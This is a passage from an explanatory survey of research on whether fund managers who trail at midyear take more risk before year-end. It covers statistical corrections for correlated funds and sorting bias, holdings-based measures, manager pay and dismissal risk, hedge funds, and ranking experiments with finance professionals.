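Brown and colleagues judged their percentages with a chi-squared test, which measures how far a table departs from what chance would produce. For a table split at both medians, the statistic is

Q = 16N(f − 0.25)²

where N is the number of funds and f is the share of funds that are losers with a high ratio. In 1991, Goriaev and colleagues had 392 funds and an f of 34.82%, which gives a Q of 60.5. Anything above 3.84 counts as significant at the usual 5% level, so this looks overwhelming.

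The formula treats every fund as a separate piece of evidence, but growth funds own many of the same shares. If a third of the midyear losers are heavily invested in oil companies and oil prices become turbulent in October, the volatility ratios of all those funds rise together, and one event moves dozens of funds into the predicted cell. In another year the oil funds might be winners, and the same turbulence would shift the results against the prediction.

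Goriaev and colleagues simulated each year 10,000 times to find out how far the percentage can differ from 25% by chance. In the simulations, no manager reacts to the rankings, but the funds' returns are as closely correlated as they were in reality. The table compares the resulting p-values with the conventional ones. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as far from 25% as the observed one if midyear position and later risk are unrelated.

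| Period | Losers with a high ratio | p-value if funds are independent | p-value with correlated funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 14.06% | below 0.0001 | 0.07 |
| 1983 | 17.19% | 0.0001 | 0.09 |
| 1987 | 31.00% | 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| 1991 | 34.82% | below 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| 1993 | 18.75% | below 0.0001 | 0.19 |
| 1980–1991 | 26.86% | 0.0001 | 0.22 |
| 1976–1994 | 25.01% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Only 1991 remains significant at the 5% level, and about one year in nineteen should be significant by chance. The gap between the two p-values for 1991 shows how little independent information the funds provide. The formula gives a result of 34.82% a p-value of 0.04 when the sample has about 28 independent funds, not 392.

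The results for small and young funds, where Brown and colleagues had seen the strongest response, did not support the hypothesis either. Among small funds, the results were significant in 1983 and 1991, but in 1983 winners raised risk more than losers. Among young funds, they were significant in 1978 and 1983, and winners raised risk more in both years. Regressions that used the size of each fund's return, not just whether it was above or below the median, also gave significant results only in 1978 and 1983, and winners again raised risk more.

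The correction doesn't change Brown and colleagues' percentages, but we can no longer be confident that they reflect more than luck. The simulations don't rule out a modest effect of rankings on managers' risk-taking, because a sample with only as much information as a few dozen independent funds would usually miss it. The journal version of the paper is titled *Yet another look at mutual fund tournaments* (2005).

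### The sorting bias

Volatility tends to return to its usual level after being unusually high or low, a pattern called mean reversion. In *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Schwarz (2012) showed that mean reversion can produce false evidence of a tournament, because sorting funds by first-half returns also sorts them by first-half risk.

Suppose 100 funds all have a usual volatility of 15%. In the first half of the year, by chance, 50 of them have a volatility of 18% and 50 have 12%. The stock market rises, which helps the more volatile funds, so 30 of those become midyear winners and 20 become losers. Of the less volatile funds, 20 become winners and 30 become losers. In the second half, every fund returns to 15%. The volatility ratio is then 15 ÷ 12, or 1.25, for each fund that was less volatile in the first half, and 15 ÷ 18, or 0.83, for each of the others.

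| | Ratio of 1.25 | Ratio of 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| Midyear losers | 30 funds | 20 funds |
| Midyear winners | 20 funds | 30 funds |

In the example, 30% of funds are losers with a high ratio, close to the figure Brown and colleagues found for 1989 to 1991, even though no manager has made a decision. If the market had fallen, the volatile funds would have been more likely to be losers, and the share would have been 20%. Mean reversion can therefore produce a tournament in one year and a reverse tournament in the next, which may be why earlier studies disagreed.

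Unlike Busse, and unlike Goriaev and colleagues, Schwarz still found an effect after his correction. Losing managers raised risk in the second half of the year whether the market had risen or fallen in the first half. A leftover sorting bias should change direction with the market, so it is unlikely to explain this result.

Schwarz argued that sorting bias also affects regressions, even though they often control for first-half volatility, which should account for mean reversion. Karoui and Meier (2015) discuss how to correct the bias in regressions in *A note on sorting bias correction in regression-based mutual fund tournament tests*.

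### Risk that changes without a decision

Another way to deal with mean reversion is to look for deliberate changes in risk. Cullen, Gasbarro and colleagues tried this in *Mutual Fund Risk* (2009), using the quarterly shareholdings of 3,142 US funds between 1991 and 2006. They ranked the shares in each fund by their contribution to the fund's risk and divided them into 20 groups of equal value. They classified a manager's trades as a deliberate attempt to raise risk if purchases were concentrated in the riskiest groups and sales in the safest, to a degree that chance would rarely produce. They classified the opposite pattern as a deliberate attempt to lower risk.

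Risk reverted to the mean across all funds, but not among those that had changed their risk deliberately, which suggests that the method separates intended changes from accidental ones fairly well. Funds that had done badly were, if anything, slightly more likely to trade towards lower volatility, and past performance was unrelated to deliberate changes in tracking error. The deliberate changes therefore did not look like a tournament, in which losing funds would raise their risk. However, the method covers only the shares in the portfolio, so it misses managers who raise risk by investing spare cash or buying derivatives.

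Cullen and colleagues also report an opposing result from Chen and Pennacchi, who found that managers of poorly performing funds tend to raise tracking error but not total volatility. Tracking error better measures an attempt to catch up, but most of the tests based on Brown and colleagues' work use total volatility.

A fund's risk can also rise without any trading by its manager. Shares that have fallen in price tend to become more volatile, partly because of debt. Suppose a company's business is worth $100 million and it owes $40 million, so its shares are worth $60 million. A 5% change in the value of the business moves the shares by 8.3%. If the business falls to $80 million, the shares are worth $40 million, and a 5% change then moves them by 10%. A losing fund probably owns many such shares, so its volatility may rise relative to a winning fund's even if neither manager trades.

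Karoui and Meier (2015), in *Fund performance and subsequent risk*, used holdings to separate this passive change from the change caused by managers' trading. After removing the passive part, they found only weak evidence of a tournament.

### Years and places where the pattern reverses

Jans and Otten applied the original test to 422 British equity funds from 1989 to 2003. They tried five interim dates, from the end of April to the end of August, and included funds that had closed. Over the whole period, only the May date gave a significant result, and it showed winners raising risk more than losers, contrary to the hypothesis.

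Splitting the period produced a clearer pattern. Losers raised risk more than winners at four of the five dates from 1989 to 1996, but winners raised it more at four of the five from 1997 to 2003. The losers of the earlier years also closed some of the gap in risk-adjusted performance, while the winners of the later years kept their lead.

Jans and Otten suggest that midyear leaders learned from Brown and colleagues' 1996 study that losers gamble, and then began to take more risk themselves, as Taylor's game between two funds predicts. But nothing in the data ties the change to that article. The test also treats the funds as independent, which makes the statistical evidence look stronger than it is. Jans and Otten hoped to reduce this problem by including funds with many different investment styles. But funds within one style still move together, so a style that does well in the spring and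 turns volatile in the autumn will put a whole group of winners in the same cell. Because the funds are correlated, a reversal between an eight-year period and a seven-year one could easily be luck.

Melton, Zorn and DeFusco, in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found no sign of a tournament among US funds that invest globally or internationally. Swade, Köchling and Posch (2021), in *Managerial behavior in fund tournaments*, rated managers with TrueSkill, a Microsoft algorithm popular in competitive video gaming. The highly rated managers took more risk in the second half of the year than the others, which Swade and colleagues attribute to self-confidence. If that is right, some of the risk-taking near year-end is not an attempt to catch up.

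### Leaders with a large lead

The largest of these mutual fund tests reverses the usual account of which funds respond to the deadline. Chen and colleagues tested their model, in which leaders play safe once they are far enough ahead, on daily returns for 58,419 fund-years between 1999 and 2022. They ranked funds at the end of June within each of twelve styles, such as large-company growth, and classed the top fifth as leaders and the bottom fifth as trailers. They then compared the change in each group's annualised volatility from the first half of the year to the second with the change for the middle three fifths.

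Leaders cut their volatility by 0.42 percentage points more than the middle group did, and trailers cut theirs by 0.34 points more. Leaders' volatility therefore fell slightly relative to trailers', as Brown and colleagues had found, but trailers had not taken more risk. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers who are far behind may fear for their jobs.

Funds with bigger leads cut their volatility more, by 0.63 percentage points for each extra point of lead over the fund at the 80th percentile. The median leader was ahead by 1.5 points, and 95% of leaders were ahead by less than 3.4. Hardly any fund has the 10-point lead that Chen and colleagues use as their example, which corresponds to a cut of 6.3 points. A fund ahead by 3.4 points would be expected to cut its volatility by about 1.1 points more than the median leader.

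A small group of funds produces almost all of the effect. The next table shows the change in volatility, relative to the middle group, for leaders at different ranks and two starting dates.

| Rank at the starting date | From July to December | December only |
|---|---|---|
| 80th to 90th percentile | +0.10 points | −0.11 points |
| 90th to 95th percentile | +0.01 points | −1.14 points |
| Top 5% | −1.90 points | −2.27 points |

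Among the leading funds, only the top 5% cut risk in July. By December the funds just below them do too, which fits the model's prediction that a smaller lead is worth protecting when rivals have less time to overtake it. Trailing funds also cut risk, but by less as the year goes on, and in the last months the cut is no longer distinguishable from zero.

Mean reversion could explain part of this. A very volatile fund is more likely than a calm one to finish June near the top or bottom of its group. If its volatility then falls back to normal, funds at both extremes will appear to cut risk, and the most extreme will appear to cut it most, which is roughly what the data show. Chen and colleagues respond that the cuts grow faster with distance among leaders than among trailers, which simple mean reversion would not predict. They also find similar results after removing returns from general market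 movements and from common styles, such as investing in small or cheap companies. This difference between leaders and trailers is the better evidence of deliberate behaviour, but it is smaller than the headline figures for leaders.

The correlation problem also remains. Chen and colleagues compare funds only with others of the same style in the same year, which removes shocks that affect a whole style. But their margins of error account for correlation between one fund's results in different years, not between different funds' results in the same year.

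### Hedge funds

Andrews and Gadgil (2024), researchers at the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, found a different pattern among hedge funds in *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting*. They used confidential reports that large funds must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Funds can more easily leave out or smooth bad results in commercial databases, where reporting is voluntary. The sample has 10,274 fund-years from 2013 to 2022, and the median fund had $1.1 billion in assets.

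Andrews and Gadgil regressed the change in volatility between the two halves of the year on midyear performance. They controlled for first-half volatility, to keep mean reversion from driving the result, and for changes in autocorrelation and investor flows. With these controls, monthly volatility in the second half was 0.2 percentage points higher for funds ranked at the bottom at midyear than for those at the top, compared with an average monthly volatility of 4%. Funds below their high-water mark also raised volatility by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more than other funds.

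Laggards drive this overall effect, but the relationship is U-shaped. Funds in the bottom fifth raised volatility most, and funds in the top fifth also raised it relative to the middle. The effect for laggards is steadier from year to year than the effect for top funds, which reverses in some years. An earlier study by Brown, Goetzmann and Park, based on a commercial database, found nearly the opposite, with strong performers cutting risk and poor performers changing little. Andrews and Gadgil suggest that selective reporting, changes in the industry or the larger size of the funds in their sample might explain the difference.

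Among funds in the bottom fifth, those whose investors could all withdraw within a month raised monthly volatility by 0.2 points more than those whose investors could not. Laggards that depended on a few large investors also raised risk more. This suggests that managers are trying to prevent withdrawals, which fits poorly with the usual explanation for mutual funds, that managers can gamble because investors are slow to leave a losing fund. Funds that borrowed responded less, perhaps because their lenders were watching.

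Laggards and top funds raised their volatility in different ways. Laggards increased their leverage by about 10 percentage points more than their peers. They also traded less, which Andrews and Gadgil interpret as a move into positions that are harder to sell. Top funds mostly stayed with the same kinds of assets but took positions that moved less closely with other hedge funds. A top fund that only wanted to protect its rank would have taken positions that moved more closely with those funds.

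### The size of the effect

The four-cell table records only whether a fund is above or below the median, so it doesn't show how much risk any fund added. The two 2024 studies do give amounts. The next table annualizes them, assuming that a hedge fund's monthly returns are independent.

| Comparison | Difference in volatility change | Average volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual funds, bottom fifth against top fifth | +0.08 points | 20% |
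| Mutual funds, top fifth against middle | −0.42 points | 20% |
| Mutual funds, top 5% against middle | −1.90 points | 20% |
| Hedge funds, bottom rank against top rank | +0.7 points | 14% |

The top row comes closest to the tournament hypothesis, and the difference there is negligible. By comparison, Chen and colleagues found that the middle group's own volatility fell by about 2 points from the first half of a typical year to the second.

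The hedge fund effect is larger, at about 5% of average volatility, but it would do little to help a manager catch up. If the fund in the earlier example, 5 points behind with six months left, raised its tracking error by 5%, from 10% to 10.5%, its chance of catching up would rise only from 24% to 25%.

However, these averages could reflect large increases in risk by only a few funds. If one bottom-ranked hedge fund in twenty doubled its monthly volatility from 4% to 8% and the other nineteen didn't change theirs, the group's average would rise by the same 0.2 points.

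## Fund holdings, manager pay and the risk of dismissal

The shares a fund holds can become more volatile without any trading by its manager, so the fund's returns are an unreliable guide to the risk the manager intended to take. Lists of the fund's holdings are a better guide. Several studies have combined these lists with evidence on managers' incentives, and found that how managers respond to a poor first half of the year depends heavily on how they are paid and how likely they are to lose their jobs.

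### Measuring intended risk

Suppose a fund has half its money in a share with a volatility of 10% and half in one with a volatility of 30%, and their returns are perfectly correlated. The fund's volatility is 20%. In July the manager moves to 70% in the less volatile share. In the autumn the other share's volatility jumps to 40%. The fund's volatility in the second half is 19%, so its returns suggest that the manager barely changed its risk. But at the volatilities known in July, the new portfolio had a volatility of only 16%, so the manager meant to cut risk by a fifth.

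Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2008), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking*, measure how much a fund manager intended to change risk between the first and second halves of the year. They use 26 weeks of first-half returns to calculate how volatile the fund's second-half portfolio would have been in the first half, then subtract the volatility of its actual first-half portfolio. Both figures use the same weeks of share prices, so the difference comes from the change in holdings.

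The lists of holdings have gaps. US regulators required them every quarter until 1985, every half-year until 2004, and every quarter again afterwards. Kempf and colleagues have to assume that managers change their holdings once between reports. If a manager took a large bet in October and closed it before 31 December, it wouldn't show up in the lists, and the weeks before the deadline matter most here. The year-end list also falls on the date when a manager has most reason to make the portfolio look respectable. In *Mutual Fund Strategy*, Chalmers and Dayani (2026) use quarterly lists from 1993 to 2020 and write that they would ideally observe the timing of each trade but can't.

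A smaller problem is that the holdings data are incomplete. The database that Huang and colleagues used lists only the US shares that a fund owns, which made up about 91% of the assets of the funds they studied. They added cash and bonds from another source, but derivatives can still be missing.

### Estimating the reward for performance

The tournament tests divide funds at the median and assume that those below it have more reason to gamble. Chevalier and Ellison (1995) instead estimated the reward first and used that estimate to predict which funds would take more risk. Their paper, *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1997 and uses data on growth funds and growth-and-income funds from 1982 to 1992.

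They began with the curve that links a fund's return in one year to the new money it receives afterwards. The method allows this curve to take any shape but treats other influences on flow as linear. Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan later reused the method in *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts*, controlling for the fund's size and age, its returns in the years before and after, and the growth of the whole industry.

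The table shows how extra risk would change a fund's expected flow, given its return so far, using an invented curve. A fund that finishes the year 10 points or more behind its benchmark loses 5% of its assets to withdrawals, and one that finishes 5 points behind loses 4%. A fund that finishes level has no net flow. Finishing 5, 10, 15 or 20 points ahead brings in new money equal to 10%, 30%, 40% or 45% of assets. In the last months of the year, the fund is equally likely to gain or lose 5 points if it takes low risk, or 10 points if it takes high risk.

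| Position in September | Expected flow, low risk | Expected flow, high risk | Gain from extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points behind | −4.5% | −2.5% | +2.0 |
| 5 points behind | −2.5% | +2.5% | +5.0 |
| Level | +3.0% | +12.5% | +9.5 |
| 5 points ahead | +15.0% | +18.0% | +3.0 |
| 10 points ahead | +25.0% | +22.5% | −2.5 |

On this curve, the fund level with its benchmark has the most to gain. The fund 10 points behind is too far back for a good autumn to bring in much money, and the fund 10 points ahead has already attracted most of the money it can. This order would change with a different curve. According to Huang and colleagues, Chevalier and Ellison found that funds well ahead of their peers could also have a reason to add risk, because it might put them on a published list of top performers.

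Chevalier and Ellison then compared each fund's shareholdings in September with those in December, measuring risk by the portfolio's tracking error. Funds changed their risk in the last quarter in the direction the curve predicted for their position. This is closer to a test of motive than the four-cell table, because the prediction comes from separate data on flows and the outcome from the managers' own portfolios.

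This argument depends on the relation between flow and performance being curved. If flow rose in a straight line with performance, extra risk would leave expected flow unchanged at every position, and the incentive would vanish. Spiegel and Zhang, cited by Lee and colleagues, argue that the relation is linear and that earlier studies found a curve because they specified their models wrongly. Lee and colleagues' own estimate, for 2000 to 2013, shows only a moderate curve.

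### What investors lose

Huang and colleagues asked a more practical question, which is how investors fare after a fund changes its risk. Their measure resembles the one that Kempf and colleagues use, but over a longer window:

risk shift = volatility of the latest holdings over the past 36 months − volatility of the fund's actual returns over the same 36 months

A fund that has kept the same portfolio for three years scores zero, however much the market has moved. A positive score means the fund's current portfolio is riskier than its average over that period.

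More than 25% of the 2,335 funds Huang and colleagues studied differed from their past volatility by over 2.5 percentage points in a given quarter, and 9.6% differed by over 5 points. Ordinary turnover can't easily explain this. When the researchers simulated funds that randomly replaced their shares at a rate of 100% a year, the differences had a standard deviation of 1.68 points, compared with 4.58 points for the real funds.

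The funds that cut their risk most had started with unusually high volatility and were returning to the average, whereas those that raised it most had started near the average and moved away from it. An increase in risk therefore looks more like a choice than a decrease does.

Raising risk was also a poor choice for investors. Huang and colleagues adjusted returns for the market and for three common investment styles (small companies, cheap companies and recent winners). After these adjustments, funds with stable risk lost 0.06% a month, and funds that had cut risk by more than 2.5 points lost 0.07%. Funds that had raised risk by more than 2.5 points lost 0.22% a month, which is about 1.9% a year worse than the stable funds. Huang and colleagues still found poor returns when they used risk scores from several quarters earlier.

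Funds that increased their risk by betting more on particular companies did worse than stable funds by 0.18 to 0.21 percentage points a month. Funds that increased their exposure to the market as a whole did worse by only 0.05 points, which could be due to chance. Trading costs don't seem to be the cause, because the shortfall was larger among funds that traded little.

Raising risk did improve a fund's odds of a very good year. The next table shows the chance of finishing in each part of the ranking over the following twelve months, after the same style adjustments.

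| Rank over the next year | Funds that raised risk most | Funds with stable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Top 10% | 15.2% | 8.7% |
| Bottom 10% | 17.7% | 7.1% |

The extra risk would lose the management company money in the first section's example, where a $1 billion fund earned $2 million more in fees by finishing near the top and $1 million less by finishing near the bottom. An extra 6.5% chance of the top tenth adds $130,000 to next year's expected fee, and an extra 10.6% chance of the bottom tenth takes away $106,000. The fund is also about $19 million smaller after a year of poorer returns, which costs the company another $190,000. The company would gain only if the rewards at the very top were much larger than in the example, or if the manager would have done just as badly without the extra risk.

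Huang and colleagues conclude that funds raise risk either because of the manager's incentives or because the manager lacks ability, but their comparison can't fully separate the two. A weak manager who concentrates the portfolio on a few bad ideas might have picked bad shares anyway, so the added risk may not be what harmed investors. Young funds and funds from small companies, which have more to gain from a top rank, raised risk more often, and their performance suffered more when they did. These funds otherwise performed about as well as others on average, so incentives are part of the explanation.

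Funds in the upper half of the previous year's ranking more often raised their risk, and those in the lower half more often lowered it, although a finer analysis found increases at both extremes. Losers that raised their risk underperformed losers that kept it stable by 0.16 points a month. For winners, the gap was 0.07 points and not statistically significant.

### Bonus years and dismissal years

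Fund managers who are losing at midyear may be cautious because they fear being sacked. Kempf and colleagues argue that the bonus for a top finish encourages these managers to gamble, but the threat of dismissal discourages them, because another bad half-year could end their careers. Midyear winners face little threat of dismissal and want to protect their lead.

The balance should depend on the market. After a bad year, investors put little new money into funds, bonuses shrink, companies close weak funds, and few new funds open to hire the managers who lose their jobs. Kempf and colleagues therefore classed a year as a job-fear year if the US stock market was down at the end of June, and as a bonus year if it was up. From 1980 to 2003, the job-fear years were 1982, 1984, 1992, 1994 and 2000 to 2002. Their sample has 18,924 fund-years, and they ranked each fund from 0 (worst) to 1 (best)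 among funds of its type.

| | Bonus years | Job-fear years |
|---|---|---|
| Number of years | 17 | 7 |
| Fund-years | 12,274 | 6,650 |
| Losers with a high ratio of intended to earlier risk | 27.6% | 20.8% |
| Coefficient on midyear rank | −0.009 | +0.016 |

In bonus years, the best-ranked fund raised its intended volatility by 0.9 percentage points less than the worst-ranked fund did, so losers increased their risk more. In job-fear years, the best-ranked fund raised it by 1.6 points more, compared with an average volatility of 15.2%. When all 24 years are pooled, the estimated difference is practically zero, which would wrongly suggest that managers ignore their rank.

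The strength of the response also varied with the market. Kempf and colleagues estimated a coefficient for each year and compared it with the market's return up to June. The coefficient fell by about 0.01 for each extra 10 percentage points of return, and the market's return explained 53% of the variation between years. The coefficient was lowest in 1991 (−0.030), when the market had risen 16%, and highest in 2002 (+0.033), when it had fallen 12%. This could explain why the original tournament study found its effect only from 1986 onwards, since the market was down at midyear in two of the six years before that and in none of the six years after.

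The sorting bias that Schwarz identified is a serious rival explanation. It would also make losers seem to raise risk in rising markets and cut it in falling ones, even if no manager reacted to the rankings. Measuring risk from holdings removes the part of this bias that comes from changes in the volatility of the shares themselves, but not the part that comes from changes in portfolios. A manager whose holdings happened to be unusually risky in the spring may drift back to a normal portfolio by the autumn. Huang and colleagues found that most large decreases in risk were of this kind.

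Kempf and colleagues controlled for first-half risk and for whether it had come out higher than the manager intended. Managers cut risk when it had been higher than intended but did not raise it when it had been lower, as one would expect if they worked under upper limits on risk. With these and other controls, the coefficients barely changed, to −0.007 and +0.015. But Schwarz thought such controls were insufficient. After his own correction, losers raised risk in both rising and falling markets, which contradicts the result for years when managers feared for their jobs.

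Data on dismissals give the job-fear account some independent support. In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, Chevalier and Ellison found that young managers were more likely than older ones to lose their jobs if their funds' risk differed from the average for that type of fund. Young managers also took less company-specific risk. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2011), in *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking*, modelled both incentives together and found that risk relative to peers falls as the danger of dismissal rises, other things being equal. But they also found a U-shaped pattern in which managers far ahead of their peers raise risk, and so do those far behind, who have little to lose if they expect to be dismissed anyway.

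In the study by Kempf and colleagues, managers with more than the median years in the industry reacted about half as strongly as less experienced managers in bonus years, but just as strongly in job-fear years. Another bonus apparently matters less to managers who have already earned several, but losing their job still matters to them.

### Managers' contracts

These studies all infer the manager's reward from investors' flows or from the state of the market. Since 2005 US funds have had to disclose how they pay their managers, and Lee and colleagues read the disclosures for 2005 to 2010. About 24% of the observations came from funds that did not tie managers' pay to fund performance. The rest did, though some named the benchmark and others left it vague. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Ma, Tang and Gómez, which found that bonuses could reach three times base salary and that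 managers were rewarded for beating the benchmark but not penalized for falling short.

Such a bonus is an option. If it is proportional to the margin by which the fund beats its benchmark, and zero otherwise, extra volatility is worth most to a manager who is level with the benchmark. Suppose returns are normally distributed, the margin at midyear is x points, and tracking error over the rest of the year is s points. One more point of tracking error then raises the expected margin on which the company pays the bonus by φ(x ÷ s) points, where φ is again the height of the bell curve. When s is 5 points, that is 0.40 for a manager who is level, 0.24 for one 5 points ahead or behind, and 0.05 for one 10 points ahead or behind. Extra volatility is worth little to a manager far behind, who will probably get no bonus either way, or to one far ahead, who gains from good luck about as much as they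 lose from bad.

This prediction differs from the tournament hypothesis, in which the losers take the most risk. Lee and colleagues tested the prediction on 27,141 fund-years of data from 3,265 US equity funds between 2000 and 2013. They divided each fund's tracking error from July to December by its tracking error from January to June, and related this ratio to the square of the fund's midyear margin over its own stated benchmark. The coefficient for the median fund was −1.007, so funds closer to their benchmark raised tracking error more, as predicted. For managers without performance pay, the coefficient was −0.505 and not significantly different from zero. Managers with a clearly stated benchmark responded significantly more than managers without performance pay.

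Mean reversion could explain part of this result too. A fund with an unusually high tracking error in the spring is likely to be far above or below its benchmark by June, and its tracking error will then tend to fall. But that should happen under any contract, so the difference between contracts is the strongest part of the evidence. Lee and colleagues also matched about 5,900 fund-years on size, age, fees, style and past results, and the difference remained. However, companies choose their pay schemes, and a firm that pays for performance may also hire bolder managers, and matching cannot control for boldness.

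When Lee and colleagues put the pay incentive and the flow incentive into the same regression, only the pay incentive was significant. Among the funds that increased their tracking error the most, however, poor performance made a difference and distance did not, which fits the idea that managers in deep trouble gamble to save their jobs. Managers who owned more of their own fund shifted risk less.

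The estimated response is very small for an ordinary fund. Lee and colleagues compute returns as decimals, so a fund 10 points from its benchmark has a distance of 0.01. The coefficient then implies a ratio about 0.01 lower than for a fund level with its benchmark, which is the difference between a tracking error of 5% and one of 4.95%. An alternative estimate gives a coefficient of −2.396, which still implies a small response. These estimates are hard to reconcile with their claim that risk-shifting driven by these contracts costs investors about $26 billion a year. That figure is based on the method of Huang and colleagues, so it is subject to the same doubt about how much of the poor performance is due to the risk-shifting and how much to the managers who do it.

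### Separating the deadline from the reward

Almost every manager in these studies faces the same deadline, 31 December. Kempf and colleagues compare years in which the reward for winning and the penalty for losing differ, and find that the managers' response reverses direction. Lee and colleagues compare contracts, and find a clear response only where the contract pays for performance. Because the deadline stays the same, these results can show how rewards and penalties affect risk-taking, but not what the deadline adds. In theory, option-like pay leads to gambling only when the contract has an end, but the data can't test this because they include no group without an end date.

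Funds can gain from taking risk even without a deadline. Chalmers and Dayani found that some funds hold shares that turn out to be either big winners or big losers, and that they do so year after year. These funds had a monthly volatility of 3.49%, compared with 2.44% for funds that avoided such shares. They attracted more money and charged higher fees, though their risk-adjusted returns were no better. Their persistence fits a strategy for attracting investors better than an attempt to catch up by December.

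Evidence from timing within the year is mixed. Chevalier and Ellison saw the predicted changes between September and December, but did not compare them with spring changes for funds in the same position. *Compensation Incentives and Risk Taking Behavior*, a Federal Reserve paper on funds from 1976 to 1993, reports that average risk peaked in the first quarter, when the deadline was furthest away. It also reports that losers took extra risk only in the early years of that period, and that winners cut risk near year-end only in the later years. Lee and colleagues' result holds when they leave out November and December, so it doesn't depend on what managers do just before the deadline.

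Lee and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of the horizon in a variation of their analysis that assumed companies judge managers over two years. They measured performance over the first 18 months and risk over the last six. The coefficient on distance fell to a third of its former size, which they interpret as a sign that a longer horizon discourages risk-taking. But the drop seems to reflect the longer performance period instead. If a fund's relative returns in successive half-years are independent, its squared margin is on average three times as large after 18 months as after six, so a coefficient one third the size implies the same response from a fund at a typical distance. The test also changed only the period the researchers assumed, not the managers' contracts.

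A proper comparison would need managers with the same bonus formula but different evaluation dates, such as June at some companies and December at others. If the deadline matters, managers equally far from their benchmarks should change their risk in the spring at the first group and in the autumn at the second, then go back to normal once the date has passed. Each group would also need colleagues with the same date but pay that rises and falls in proportion to performance. If those colleagues didn't react as the date approached, the deadline would matter only in combination with a lopsided reward.

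Disclosures about pay could supply part of this, since the periods over which companies judge their managers range from one quarter to ten years. But well over 90% of the contracts that Lee and colleagues read base a significant part of the bonus on a single year's results, even when they also count longer periods. Researchers therefore have very few managers without an annual deadline to compare with the others.

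## Experiments and contests with rankings and end dates

An experiment can supply the comparison groups that fund data lack, by giving two groups the same investments and pay but showing only one a ranking. *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) reports such an experiment with 252 finance professionals and 432 students.

### Showing investors their rank

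Participants divided a portfolio between a safe asset that returned 1.5% each period and a risky one with an expected return of 3.6% and a volatility of 15.9%. They played for eight periods and carried their wealth from one to the next. They could borrow at the safe rate to hold up to 200% of their wealth in the risky asset, and the percentage they held in it is the measure of risk. Professionals started with €90 and students with €30, and each participant had a 20% chance of receiving their winnings in cash.

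Kirchler and colleagues put the participants in groups of six and ran three versions of the game. In the baseline version, pay depended only on a participant's own final wealth, and nobody saw how the others were doing. The ranking version used the same pay rule, but everyone saw an anonymous league table of the group after each period. In the tournament version, the table also determined pay. The top three shared the group's combined wealth, with half going to the winner, and the bottom three got nothing.

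An earlier draft with the same title, by Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016), gives more detailed results for the first 204 professionals.

| Version | Average share in the risky asset | Change for each place lower in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88% | −2.8 points (not significant) |
| Ranking | 104% | +5.7 points |
| Tournament | 111% | +7.8 points |

Professionals in first place held about 95% in the risky asset whether or not they could see the ranking table. Those in the bottom three places held between 116% and 120% when they could see it, about 30 percentage points more than professionals in the same places who could not.

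In the published study of all 252 professionals, those who were behind still took significantly more risk when they saw the ranking. The increase in the overall average is less certain. *Social Motives and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2021) reused the full data and found averages of 97.0% in the baseline and 104.4% with the ranking, a difference that could be due to chance. Thirty extra people in the baseline group had raised its average from about 90% to 97%, so the 30-point gap among those who were behind may also be smaller in the full data.

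Professionals reacted to the league table about as strongly when it had no effect on their pay as when it did. Students who were behind took more risk only when it affected their pay. In a later study with 864 students and 330 professionals, Lindner and colleagues tested the effect of announcing the winner or the loser to the whole room at the end. With a ranking and an announcement, students who were behind also took more risk than those ahead, even though no money depended on their rank. The announcement had little additional effect on professionals, who apparently already cared about their rank.

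A professional who raised the portfolio's risky share from 95% to 118% increased its volatility from 15.1% to 18.8% a period, but also its expected return from 3.5% to 4.0%. By contrast, the mutual funds that raised their risk most did worse for their investors than funds with stable risk.

Professionals who received their winnings got an average of €112 for a 20-minute game, which is a high stake for the time involved. But nobody could lose a job, a client or next year's bonus. Fear of dismissal seems to restrain real managers in bad years, so the game may exaggerate how much they would gamble. It also can't show whether someone who bets more for 20 minutes would keep doing so for six months.

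These results compare people at different ranks. They don't measure the effect of the deadline, because every group played eight periods and early periods were not compared with late ones. To measure that effect, researchers would need other groups that played sixteen periods or did not know when the game would end. They could then check whether people who were equally far behind took more risk with fewer periods left, as the formula for catching a leader implies.

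### Random ranks and a client's money

The lowest-ranked participants have usually also had poor returns, and professionals in the baseline version took more risk after poor returns even without seeing their rank. Kirchler and colleagues adjusted for this statistically. A later experiment avoided the problem by assigning ranks at random. It also had professionals invest for real clients, which makes it a more direct test of risk-shifting.

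For *Delegated investment decisions and rankings*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2020) recruited 805 US finance professionals online. A computer placed each participant in a group of six and assigned a starting sum between $31.50 and $54, with a gap of $4.50 between ranks. Participants then chose between a certain $2.25 and a lottery with a 75% chance of winning $9 and a 25% chance of losing $18. The lottery is also worth $2.25 on average, so it adds risk but no expected return.

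Winning the gamble was enough to move a professional up two places from the starting order, and losing it was enough to move one down four. The professional in last place therefore couldn't drop any further by gambling, and the one in first place couldn't move up.

A quarter of the professionals played for themselves, and the rest played for clients who had put in their own money and agreed in writing to bear any losses. The shares in the table follow from the study's statistical estimates.

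| Whose money | Professional's pay | Top three ranks choosing the lottery | Bottom three ranks choosing the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional's own | Own result | 50% | 62% |
| Client's | Same as the client's | 50% | 60% |
| Client's, with an on-screen reminder | Same as the client's | 56% | 64% |
| Client's, with an on-screen reminder | Fixed at $45 | 61% | 60% |

Professionals who were behind in the ranking took extra risk with a client's money almost as readily as with their own. Reminding them that the client was paying with his own money did not prevent this. The ranking did not affect anyone's pay, so the professionals were exposing clients to extra risk just to rank higher.

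The gap in risk-taking between ranks disappeared when professionals received a fixed fee, but mostly because those in the top three places gambled more, not because those at the bottom gambled less. The result is therefore weak support for flat pay as a remedy. The rank effect under fixed pay also did not differ significantly from the effect in the otherwise identical version with shared results, and Kirchler and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

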